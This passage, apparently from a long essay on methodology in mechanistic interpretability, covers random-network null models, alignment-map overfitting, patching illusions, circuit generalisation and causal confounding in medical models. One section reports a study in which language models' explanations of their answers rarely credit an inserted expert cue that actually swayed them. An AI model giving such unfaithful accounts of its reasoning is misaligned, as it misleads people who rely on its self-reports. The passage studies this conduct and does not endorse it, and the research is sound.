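These examples don't account for the whole problem, which grew quickly with network size. As the team increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit labelling. The larger circuit counts are underestimates, because the team skipped circuits that used most of the network. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

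Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models might therefore be less ambiguous than the toy networks, since they must compute far more with each unit, but nobody can check this by counting all the circuits in a language model. Méloux and colleagues examined the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

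### Sentiment in a network that learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analyses tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

The dead-salmon paper reports an equivalent result for language models. Méloux and colleagues replaced the weights of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe did better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied also correlated with sentiment.

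This is probably because random weights still turn different words into different activations, so the average for a sentence retains some information about which words it contained. A probe can then learn from labelled examples that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews. The probe learns about sentiment from the labels, and BERT supplies only an encoding of the words.

Méloux and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still obtained features that looked interpretable. Some of the structure in text can survive a random computation, so an interpretable feature is weak evidence that the model learned the corresponding concept.

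The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on random versions of the same network, including training a new probe for each. These networks serve as a null model, a comparison system in which the claimed mechanism is absent. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network could pass the usual 5% threshold only by beating all 20.

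With 1,000 film-review sentences, sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed this test, and the effects were much smaller than a comparison with guessing had suggested. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a larger test might have detected it.

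The choice of null model also determines what passing a test shows. In a third experiment, the team probed Pythia 160M for the locations of places. For comparison, they randomised its layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token. The embeddings already contained some geographical information, but the trained model's final layers still beat the random ones, which is evidence that the trained layers added something to the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested only whether training mattered somewhere in the model.

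Méloux and colleagues describe beating a random network as a very low bar. The test rules out findings that require no learning, but it can't distinguish between two explanations with the same score in the trained network, because both have the same advantage over the random networks.

### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interchange interventions can be as uninformative as probes if researchers may look for an algorithm's variables in any way they like. This is true even though interchange interventions seem more demanding, because a swap must change the output in the way the algorithm predicts.

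Distributed alignment search in effect rotates an activation, swaps some of the resulting coordinates with those from another run, and rotates back. Sutter and colleagues replace the rotation with an arbitrary reversible function, which they call an alignment map. They prove that some alignment map gives a perfect match between a network and an algorithm under five assumptions:

1. One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of finite strings of text.
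2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, for any desired output, there is some activation that would make the remaining layers produce it. This can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.
4. The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
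5. The network solves the task, so its output agrees with the algorithm's on every input.

The map can work like a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for Mary and John sentences in which one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and the model outputs the other name. Each sentence has its own activation, so a map can assign the right value of this variable to each activation and keep the remaining information in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the map must turn the altered coordinates back into an activation. It can use one that makes the later layers output the name that fits the new value, since the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

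This construction works even if the model has not worked out who the giver is. One could build a map for any other algorithm that solves the task and fits inside the network, so a perfect score is no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to extreme overfitting because it uses complete information about the network and every input.

The theorem does not cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, so the evidence about them is experimental. Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. On the Mary and John task, the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even when the models' weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy from the start. The accuracy of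 linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

Flexible maps can also remove evidence about where a network represents a variable. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. With linear maps, the result of comparing a pair was much easier to find in the first two layers than in the third. With flexible maps, it was almost equally easy to find in all three.

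In a further experiment, the map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the sentences that trained it. A map that had found how the model distinguishes givers from receivers should have been accurate on new names too.

### Whether such a match still explains anything

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued long ago that, on simple definitions, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the new theorem as a stronger version of that argument. They accept that a network implements every algorithm it matches, but say that not every match is a good explanation.

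Geiger and colleagues start from the view that a causal explanation identifies what one could change to change an outcome. A perfect match between an algorithm and a network does this. Every change to the algorithm's variables has a corresponding change to the network that produces the predicted result, and one can change one variable without disturbing the others. If the goal is to control one fully specified behaviour of one network, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more one could demand.

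People usually want more than that, because they have seen only a small sample of the network's behaviour and want to predict the rest. Suppose a child decides whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the two results. We would expect the child to manage with arrows too. The same prediction holds for a network only if new inputs set the right internal variables, which is unlikely if the map has little to do with how the network normally works. Geiger and colleagues therefore want tighter limits on maps used for prediction.

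Their defence of control is sound for the map in the theorem, which covers every possible input, but much weaker for the maps researchers can train, given the failure on new names. The source of the control also matters. If some activation leads to each possible answer, researchers could store one for every answer and use them to make the model produce any answer they wanted. This would give them excellent control without any knowledge of how the model chooses an answer by itself.

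Geiger and colleagues are also reassured that the maps were hard to find, writing that even reversible neural networks with several layers could not learn them. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, such networks failed to learn a map for only one algorithm, which begins by copying the first object. The same kind of map almost perfectly matched the other two algorithms for the pairs task and the algorithm for Mary and John.

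The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables found this way helped predict how models behaved on new variants of a task. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. But linear maps can also supply part of the answer themselves. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did.

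Researchers can also report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex. As Pythia 410M trained, one- and two-layer maps eventually matched it perfectly, so training had made the variable easier to find. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Fitting the same kind of map to a random network and testing both on new names avoids some of this difficulty. If the trained network has no advantage, the match probably comes more from the map than from the network.

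### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a single direction can appear to change a feature when it actually changes the model's output by activating a normally dormant pathway.

A made-up example with two coordinates, u and w, shows how this can happen. Let u be 1 if the right answer is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John", but suppose that no later layer uses it. Let w be 0 on every ordinary sentence, although later layers would respond if it changed. Some other part of the model chooses the name. On a sentence whose right answer is "John", suppose that

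Mary's lead = −3 + 6w

A researcher now patches from a "Mary" sentence, where (u, w) is (1, 0), into this "John" sentence, where it is (−1, 0).

| What the researcher patches | New (u, w) | Mary's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −3 |
| Only u | (1, 0) | −3 |
| Only w | (−1, 0) | −3 |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 3 |

The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this part to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), and the answer changes to "Mary". The diagonal combines u, which carries information, with w, which influences the answer, so a search for the most effective direction could easily select it. But the model never uses the diagonal to choose a name. A researcher could discover this by patching u and w separately, or by noticing that w is never 1 on an ordinary sentence.

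In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues' technical definition of an illusion can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. Makelov and colleagues' method could therefore reject explanations that they would consider sound. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that explanations from distributed alignment search remain useful for predicting and manipulating a model.

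In the two-coordinate example, the diagonal patch is useful for control because it makes the model answer "Mary". The claim that the model normally stores and uses the name along the diagonal is still false. Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching altogether, and they explore what further evidence would show that a direction is faithful to the model.

### Deciding in advance what would count against a claim

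When a language model explains an answer it has already given, it may reuse what led to the answer or just construct a plausible story. Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested this in *What Would Falsify It?* with a cause known in advance. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations credited the expert in under 2% of cases for two models and 6.4% for the third.

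Eftekharizadeh looked for signs that the models were still using the expert's choice internally when they explained themselves. Each kind of evidence had a control that resembled the real intervention but removed the information about which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh fixed the controls and pass marks before analysing the final test data.

| Favourable evidence | Control | Outcome |
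|---|---|---|
| A few components carry much of the effect | Random components of the same type and layer | The chosen components had 1.85 times the effect, short of the required 2 |
| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation's next-word scores by 0.194 | Activations from a run in which the expert named another option | A change of 0.189, almost the same |
| Removing a direction that encodes the expert's choice has an effect | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels | In Llama 3.2 3B, 61–76% of the same effect |

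A less careful study would have accepted the direction. It encoded the expert's choice with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Removing it had a small but clear effect, about 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. This was larger than the effect of removing random directions with the same overall geometry as the model's activations. Only the control with scrambled labels showed that the fitting procedure could produce most of the effect without any information about what the expert had chosen. The direction therefore failed the rule, which required the control's share of the effect to be below 50%, even at the top of its margin of error.

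Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each intervention changed the activations. Removing two directions of equal length can change an activation by very different amounts, depending on how far the activation points along each one. In the comparison with scrambled labels, the changes were similar in size, so the size of the change doesn't explain that result.

The only success came in a fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, where swapping activations along the direction passed every rule. But the swap changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled-label control did and about twelve times as much as the random control, which may explain the pass. Eftekharizadeh reports this imbalance alongside the result and leaves the rules unchanged. Fixing the rules in advance left them imperfect but prevented a quiet correction after the result was known.

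Keeping the final test data separate also mattered. In the same model, removing the direction seemed to have an effect when measured on the data used to make design choices. On the test data, the estimated effect had the opposite sign, and its interval included zero.

A failed test here means only that the study has not established the claim for one route through the model. The models may still use the expert's choice in a way these interventions missed. Even a clean pass would have been ambiguous, because changing the expert's choice while holding the model's answer fixed also changes whether the expert agrees with that answer, and the model might respond to the agreement instead.

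### Which remedies rule out rivals

Stating an assumption rules out some rival mechanisms, but only for readers who accept it. If researchers assume that a model stores its variables along straight directions, they exclude the lookup tables in Sutter and colleagues' theorem without evidence against those tables. Stating the assumption is still useful, as Lin and Liu argued, because readers can see which rivals remain and the assumption can be tested.

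Matched controls rule out the possibility that any equally large or equally flexible intervention would have worked as well. Li and Subramani use random sets of components as controls for circuits. Directions fitted to scrambled labels can serve as controls for fitted directions, provided the edits are also similar in size.

Deciding in advance which results would falsify a claim stops researchers from trying one location, map or threshold after another until something passes, though it doesn't eliminate any mechanism by itself. The temptation to keep trying is serious when a tiny network has tens of thousands of explanations to choose from.

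To decide between rivals that have passed all these tests, researchers can work out what each one predicts under many possible interventions, then run the interventions for which the predictions differ most. A lookup table and a real variable for the giver should give different results on new names. The two labellings of the XOR unit predict different results only if someone turns on the signal for "neither input is on" and turns off the one for "not both". That experiment is easy, but it puts the network in a state that no input produces, so anyone interested only in ordinary inputs can treat the two labellings as one explanation.

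Sometimes no practical test can distinguish the rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons* suggests a Bayesian way of reporting such cases. Researchers would give each explanation a prior probability, update it after each test, and publish the resulting distribution. If the tests can't distinguish two explanations, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

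## How far a tested regularity extends

An explanation that outperformed its rivals on one set of sentences may still fail on other sentences or in another model. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) sets a standard for explanation that generalisations about trained models have a better chance of meeting than the traditional one. The traditional standard requires deriving what is explained from a law, and a generalisation with exceptions does not count as a law.

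### Invariance and its degrees

For Woodward, a generalisation explains an outcome if it correctly describes how changing the cause would change the outcome. It must therefore be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some, but not necessarily all, interventions on the variables it mentions.

A regularity can hold under some changes without being causal, because even accidental generalisations do that. Woodward's example, "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes", would have been just as true with Mars in a different position, but moving a penny into the pocket would not have turned it into a dime. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm only because air pressure affects both. If someone repeatedly fixed the needle at random positions, the readings would no longer predict storms. The cryptographic feature in GPT-2 small resembled the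 barometer, since it was much stronger when the model failed but subtracting it didn't prevent the failures.

A regularity can have no exceptions and still not explain its instances. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, but that doesn't explain why Mr Jones isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped taking them.

A generalisation can explain without being a law. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, in which someone measures how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on how far the driver presses the accelerator. The relationship fails on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic cleans the spark plugs, and a hard enough push breaks the pedal. Within these limits, the driver can use it to control the speed, so Woodward counts it as explanatory. The explanation is shallow because it shows what would have happened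 in only a few other circumstances. The engineering principles behind the engine cover many more, including hills and repairs.

That comparison is easy because the engineering principles hold everywhere the pedal relationship does, and in other conditions too. The van der Waals equation extends the ideal gas law in the same way. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure, volume and temperature. The van der Waals equation, (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT for one mole, corrects for the attraction between molecules (a) and the space they take up (b). It holds wherever the ideal gas law does, and in some conditions where the ideal gas law fails.

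### Which changes matter most

We can't rank most claims about models this way. If one claim holds for many kinds of prompt but only in GPT-2 small, and another holds in ten models but only for one sentence template, neither range contains the other.

Woodward answers that each science treats some changes as more important than others. Physicists, for example, expect a fundamental law to hold in every place, at every time and in every orientation, because they have found laws that do. One objection is that the degree of invariance then depends partly on what researchers in a field care about. Woodward can reply that experience taught physicists which changes to care about, but interpretability researchers have much less experience. They can still decide which changes matter based on how a claim will be used. A company that updates its model every month mostly needs to know whether the claim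 still holds after further training, whereas someone filtering French text needs to know whether it holds in French.

Azhar and Loeb (2020), in *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, argue that an explanation's depth depends on more than its range of invariance. Writing about physics, they consider an explanation deeper if the outcome stays much the same when the quantities behind it change. Suppose researchers find two directions that make a model polite, one only at strengths between 3.9 and 4.1 and the other anywhere from 2 to 8. The researchers may know exactly how politeness depends on strength in both cases, and both relationships may hold for equally many prompts. Even so, the first direction is more fragile, because a slight error in strength would stop it from working.

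### New prompts

A claim about a model can fail to extend to new prompts, new tasks, stronger interventions, later stages of training, models trained from other random seeds, or models of other sizes and designs. New prompts are the smallest step, and even there the Mary and John circuit has known limits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of these limits. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed that the circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in three models, including GPT-2 small, and found that the circuits fell into families that depended on the sentence template. A head that copies the name could keep that role while carrying quite different internal signals.

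Different circuits may still implement the same mechanism, however. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a sixth word to remember, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model should then produce the sixth word. Because the task is the same for any choice of words, the team could vary how common the words were in the models' training text. They used four frequency bands and a mixture that followed the words' natural frequencies.

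They extracted three circuits for each of five conditions from each of five Pythia models, 75 in all. Their main method, ACDC, removes connections between components one at a time if the output barely changes without them. To compare the circuits' structure, they measured the overlap between two circuits' connections on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare function, they started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. They then measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the other four.

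| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own condition (points) | Gain on others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. Connections that ACDC selected for just one condition helped almost as much on the others. The team also copied final-position activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

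Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the bands share one mechanism, and that small differences between inputs determine which of several workable routes the method keeps. But the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. The team attributes this gap to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and included most of the connections in the others. A researcher who extracts a circuit using common words should test it on rare ones, even if the full model handles both the same way.

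The team then tried a second task, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a subject despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Connections found in only one band again helped the other bands nearly as much. But two patterns that had looked systematic in the copying task did not hold. The circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and the difference in transfer reversed in four of the five models.

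### New tasks

Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks that differ much more: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, Mary and John sentences, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard school science questions. Their five main models were two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of a model's parts with the highest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of every part selected for at least half of its examples. They then measured two properties that the usual tests of circuits leave out. A circuit is *consistent* if most of the parts selected for an example also belong to the task's circuit, a share they called "reuse". It is *specific* if removing it harms its own task more than removing any one of the other five tasks' circuits does on average. They repeated the analysis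 with two ways of estimating effects and two sizes of part.

| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Extra harm from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are therefore consistent but barely specific, and circuits of neurons are specific but not consistent.

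The size of the parts probably explains much of this. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so it can count as reused even if different neurons in it matter each time. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and they made up almost all of the 24 or so parts selected for each example, so any two of these circuits were almost certain to overlap. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits for Boolean logic and for Mary and John sentences were identical.

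Parts found in only one of two circuits might still be specific to that circuit's task. Li and Subramani removed those parts separately, using stricter circuits whose parts appeared in every example. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least about as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. When its parts were removed, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

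In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text. Another put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in Mary and John sentences, so its function seems to be general. It is correct to include this head in a circuit for the Mary and John task, but its presence there explains little about how the model chooses a name.

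Removing the neuron circuit for the Mary and John task left accuracy unchanged, as expected, because the neuron circuits contain no attention heads and only attention heads can carry a name to the end of the sentence. Sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried in Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like neurons. The main contrast also held with mean ablation instead of zero ablation. However, the tasks all had short answers, and the results might differ for larger models or multi-step tasks.

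### Whether the two studies agree

Li and Subramani found many of the same parts in circuits for different tasks, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found different connections in circuits for the same task. Both results indicate that the overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether a model is doing the same thing. For example, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 medium's circuits for Mary and John sentences and for a task about coloured objects share 78% of their heads. This could mean that the tasks share an algorithm, or just that nearly every task needs those heads.

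Much of the studies' apparent disagreement about consistency probably comes from what each team counted. Reuse of heads and blocks was 88.6%, but only 21–27% of the connections in Pythia 1.4B's circuits recurred in all three extractions from the same band. Two heads can appear in every circuit even if the selected connections between them change. The low reuse of neurons might also matter less than it seems, because Li and Subramani didn't test whether the neurons selected for one example would also work for another. That kind of test changed the conclusion about connections.

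The difference over specificity is more substantial. To check that their method could detect two mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A symbol at the start of the prompt determined whether the answer was a word elsewhere in the prompt or an entry in a memorised table. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help under the other. Circuits can therefore be specific, at least in four-layer models whose two mechanisms use separate components.

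The tests also differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept selected connections and disabled the rest, while Li and Subramani removed whole heads and blocks, which destroys everything those parts do for any task. Two tasks could depend on different connections between the same heads and blocks. Running both tests on the same models would show whether this explains the different results.

### Stronger interventions and steering

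An activation may respond predictably to a small change and unpredictably to a large one. Asiaee's reduced digit network followed the original closely when few units changed and much less closely when half of them did. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits became less specific as they grew. When the team selected the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the extra harm from removing a task's own circuit fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. Very strong interventions can also hide a difference. Under zero ablation, circuits in the three largest Pythia models scored close to chance on every band, which left little room for an advantage on any band.

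Steering raises this problem directly, because the experimenter chooses how hard to push. Joshi and colleagues accept that steering can make a model refuse requests. They point out that success on the tested prompts doesn't show that it will work against new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also cite several failures:

- Tan and colleagues (2024) found that steering along a direction may not change behaviour reliably, even if a probe can read the concept from that direction accurately.
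- Turner and colleagues (2023) found that steering vectors can be miscalibrated on unfamiliar kinds of input, so a strength that suits one set of prompts may be wrong for another.
- Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023) found that edits to a model's stored facts can stop working when someone rephrases the question.

An intervention's effect may not hold when researchers combine that intervention with others. Joshi and colleagues report that "task vectors", which record how fine-tuning on a task changed a model's weights, can add together, while edits to stored facts combine less well. They treat the conditions under which steering vectors combine as an open question.

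Steering can also work on average but have the opposite effect on some prompts. If a direction raises the probability of a polite answer by 40 percentage points on three quarters of prompts and lowers it by 40 on the rest, the average effect is still an increase of 20 points. Such reversals do occur inside models. In the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition, for example, the effects of some connections changed sign between samples. A report on steering should therefore give both the average effect and the share of prompts on which the effect was reversed.

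### Later training, other seeds and other models

Most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in its training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that readers then can't tell whether a finding reflects something fundamental or an accident of that model.

Li and Subramani followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through ten checkpoints, copies saved during training. They measured reuse strictly, counting only parts selected for at least 95% of examples. Reuse reached 44–67%, depending on the task, within the first 32 billion tokens. It was at most 26% on every task from about 400 billion tokens to the end of the main run, at around 4 trillion.

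They also tested two versions of a final phase, each of which trained the model on about 51 billion more tokens of curated text. Before this phase, removing a large circuit for the Mary and John task lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of random heads and blocks. The difference was 50–70% of the model's original accuracy, but it fell to 9–13% after the final phase. A claim about how much the circuit mattered would have become badly wrong after only a little over 1% more training. The smaller difference doesn't prove that the circuit stopped mattering, because OLMo-2-1B has only 272 heads and blocks, and removing random ones also does a lot of damage.

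Broader claims seem to survive training better than claims about particular components. Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked Pythia's circuits for two tasks, one of which used Mary and John sentences, over 300 billion tokens of training and in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The overall algorithm stayed stable while the components that carried it out changed. The claim that the model finds the repeated name and suppresses it may therefore extend to a later checkpoint even if a list of the attention heads involved does not.

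Random seeds determine a network's starting weights, among other things, and they can change what it learns. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten of the small transformers with two rules, varying only the seed. Seven learned both rules almost perfectly, and six of those used separate components for the two rules in the way the team expected. Someone who studied only one of the ten could have reached a conclusion that was wrong for several of the others. Paulo and Belrose (2025), whom Biderman and colleagues cite, found that sparse autoencoders can also learn different features when they start from different random weights. A claim that names a feature may therefore not hold for another autoencoder trained on the same model.

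Some findings recur across models or languages. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that heads for producing the next item in a sequence appear in several model families. They also cite a study of Gemma 2B that found similar circuits for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. Other findings vary between models. In Li and Subramani's study, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models, but at most about half of the circuits in the Llama models.

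A pattern across models can also be absent within each of them. In the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the share of a model's connections that a circuit kept with the share of those connections that appeared in every condition. The correlation was 0.96 when they pooled the five Pythia models, but averaged 0.01 within individual models. The pooled correlation reflects differences between the models, so it doesn't help predict how circuits within Pythia 1.4B differ from each other.

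### Predicting an effect in a new mix of prompts

Sometimes researchers can calculate what an effect will be in a new setting without repeating the whole experiment. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory, called transportability, of when this is possible. Joshi and colleagues suggest that failures of model editing result from unexamined assumptions about transportability.

In the simplest case, the new setting differs only in how common each kind of prompt is. One measures the effect separately for each kind, z, and weights the results by the new proportions, P*(z):

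average effect in the new setting = Σ<sub>z</sub> P*(z) × effect(z)

Suppose steering adds 40 percentage points to the rate of polite answers on short prompts and nothing on long ones. If 80% of the test prompts were short, the average effect in the test was 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 32 points. If only 30% of users' prompts are short, the average effect for them is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 0 = 12 points. The effect on each kind of prompt is the same as in the test, but anyone who expected an average of 32 points for these users would overestimate it.

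The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The effect for each kind of prompt is the same in both settings. This could fail if the short test prompts were mostly questions while users' short prompts are mostly commands.
- The test included every kind of prompt that occurs in the new setting.
- The researcher knows the new proportions.
- Steering doesn't change which group a prompt belongs to. Grouping by the length of the *answer* could break this rule, because steering may make answers longer.
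- The model, the intervention and the way of scoring politeness are the same.

The first assumption is usually the hardest to defend. Dividing prompts into narrower groups makes it more plausible, but leaves fewer test results in each group, so each estimate is less precise.

When the second assumption fails, the researcher can still calculate limits on the overall effect. Suppose 30% of users' prompts are short, 50% are long and 20% contain computer code, which the test left out. The first two groups contribute 12 points. The effect on code prompts could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so they contribute between −20 and +20. The overall effect lies between −8 and +32 points, and the researcher can't rule out that steering makes answers less polite on average. Even a rough test on code prompts would narrow this range. If it showed that steering lowers politeness on them by no more than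 30 points, the overall effect would be at least 12 − 6 = 6 points.

Reweighting does not help with a new model, because results from GPT-2 small, however they are weighted, do not show what GPT-2 medium does with the same prompt. Researchers have to rerun the experiment on the new model, though a small sample of each kind of prompt may be enough to reveal a large change.

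## Whether the model's rule matches the cause in the world

A regularity can hold for every input and every later version of a model and still be misleading about the world. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. In *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana, who took part, says the plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. One method, which learns if-then rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

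The rule was true of the data, where asthma patients died less often than other patients because their treatment worked so well. They tended to seek care sooner, and doctors considered them very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, their risk is lower only if they get this quick and aggressive treatment. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

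The most accurate method in the comparison was a neural network, but the researchers judged it unsafe for patients because it had learned from data with the same pattern and nobody could tell which rules it followed. They used logistic regression instead. A later, more readable model had further rules of this kind. Among other factors, a history of chest pain or heart disease lowered its predicted risk (Caruana, 2022).

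The asthma rule is a causal regularity inside such a model, because changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk, possibly for every patient. It would be a mistake to read the rule as a claim about how asthma affects people.

### Two worlds that produce the same model

Some made-up death rates show why no experiment on the model can expose the mistake.

| | Asthma, intensive care | Asthma, ordinary care | No asthma, ordinary care |
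|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| World B | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose that in two possible worlds, A and B, every asthma patient gets intensive care and nobody else does. In both worlds, the death rates in the hospital's records are 5% for asthma patients and 10% for everyone else. Researchers who train a model on those records in the same way get the same weights in either world, so every ablation, patch and change of input has the same result. But sending asthma patients home would quadruple their death rate in world A and make no difference in world B.

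Testing the model on more patients from the same hospital doesn't reveal the problem, because the asthma rule makes those predictions more accurate. Knowledge of how the data arose can reveal it. For example, a doctor who sees the rule can point out that asthma patients get special treatment. Adding a column for treatment might not be enough to correct the rule. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reports that all the asthma patients in the data received aggressive care. If so, the data contain no examples of what happens to them without it, and any estimate of that risk has to come from medical knowledge or from places that treat asthma patients differently.

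Some purposes don't require a causal model. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, point out that diagnosing Alzheimer's disease early from brain scans requires only a reliable association, while preventing its progression requires knowledge of causes. Similarly, Caruana considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict deaths under existing care, but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

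*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes one such repair, which edits the model to give asthma patients an average risk. It calls the edit conservative, because their risk should arguably be above average. In world A, the edit would raise the prediction from 5% to about 10%, but the risk that matters when deciding whether to send a patient home is 20%. The editor can change the model's rule freely but has to get the right value from another source.

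### Looking for what stays the same

If a model predicts an outcome from its causes, it should keep working in any environment that leaves the causal mechanisms intact. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) is used to look for causes by searching for relationships that stay the same across environments. This is close to Woodward's idea of invariance, but IRM uses invariance to guide training.

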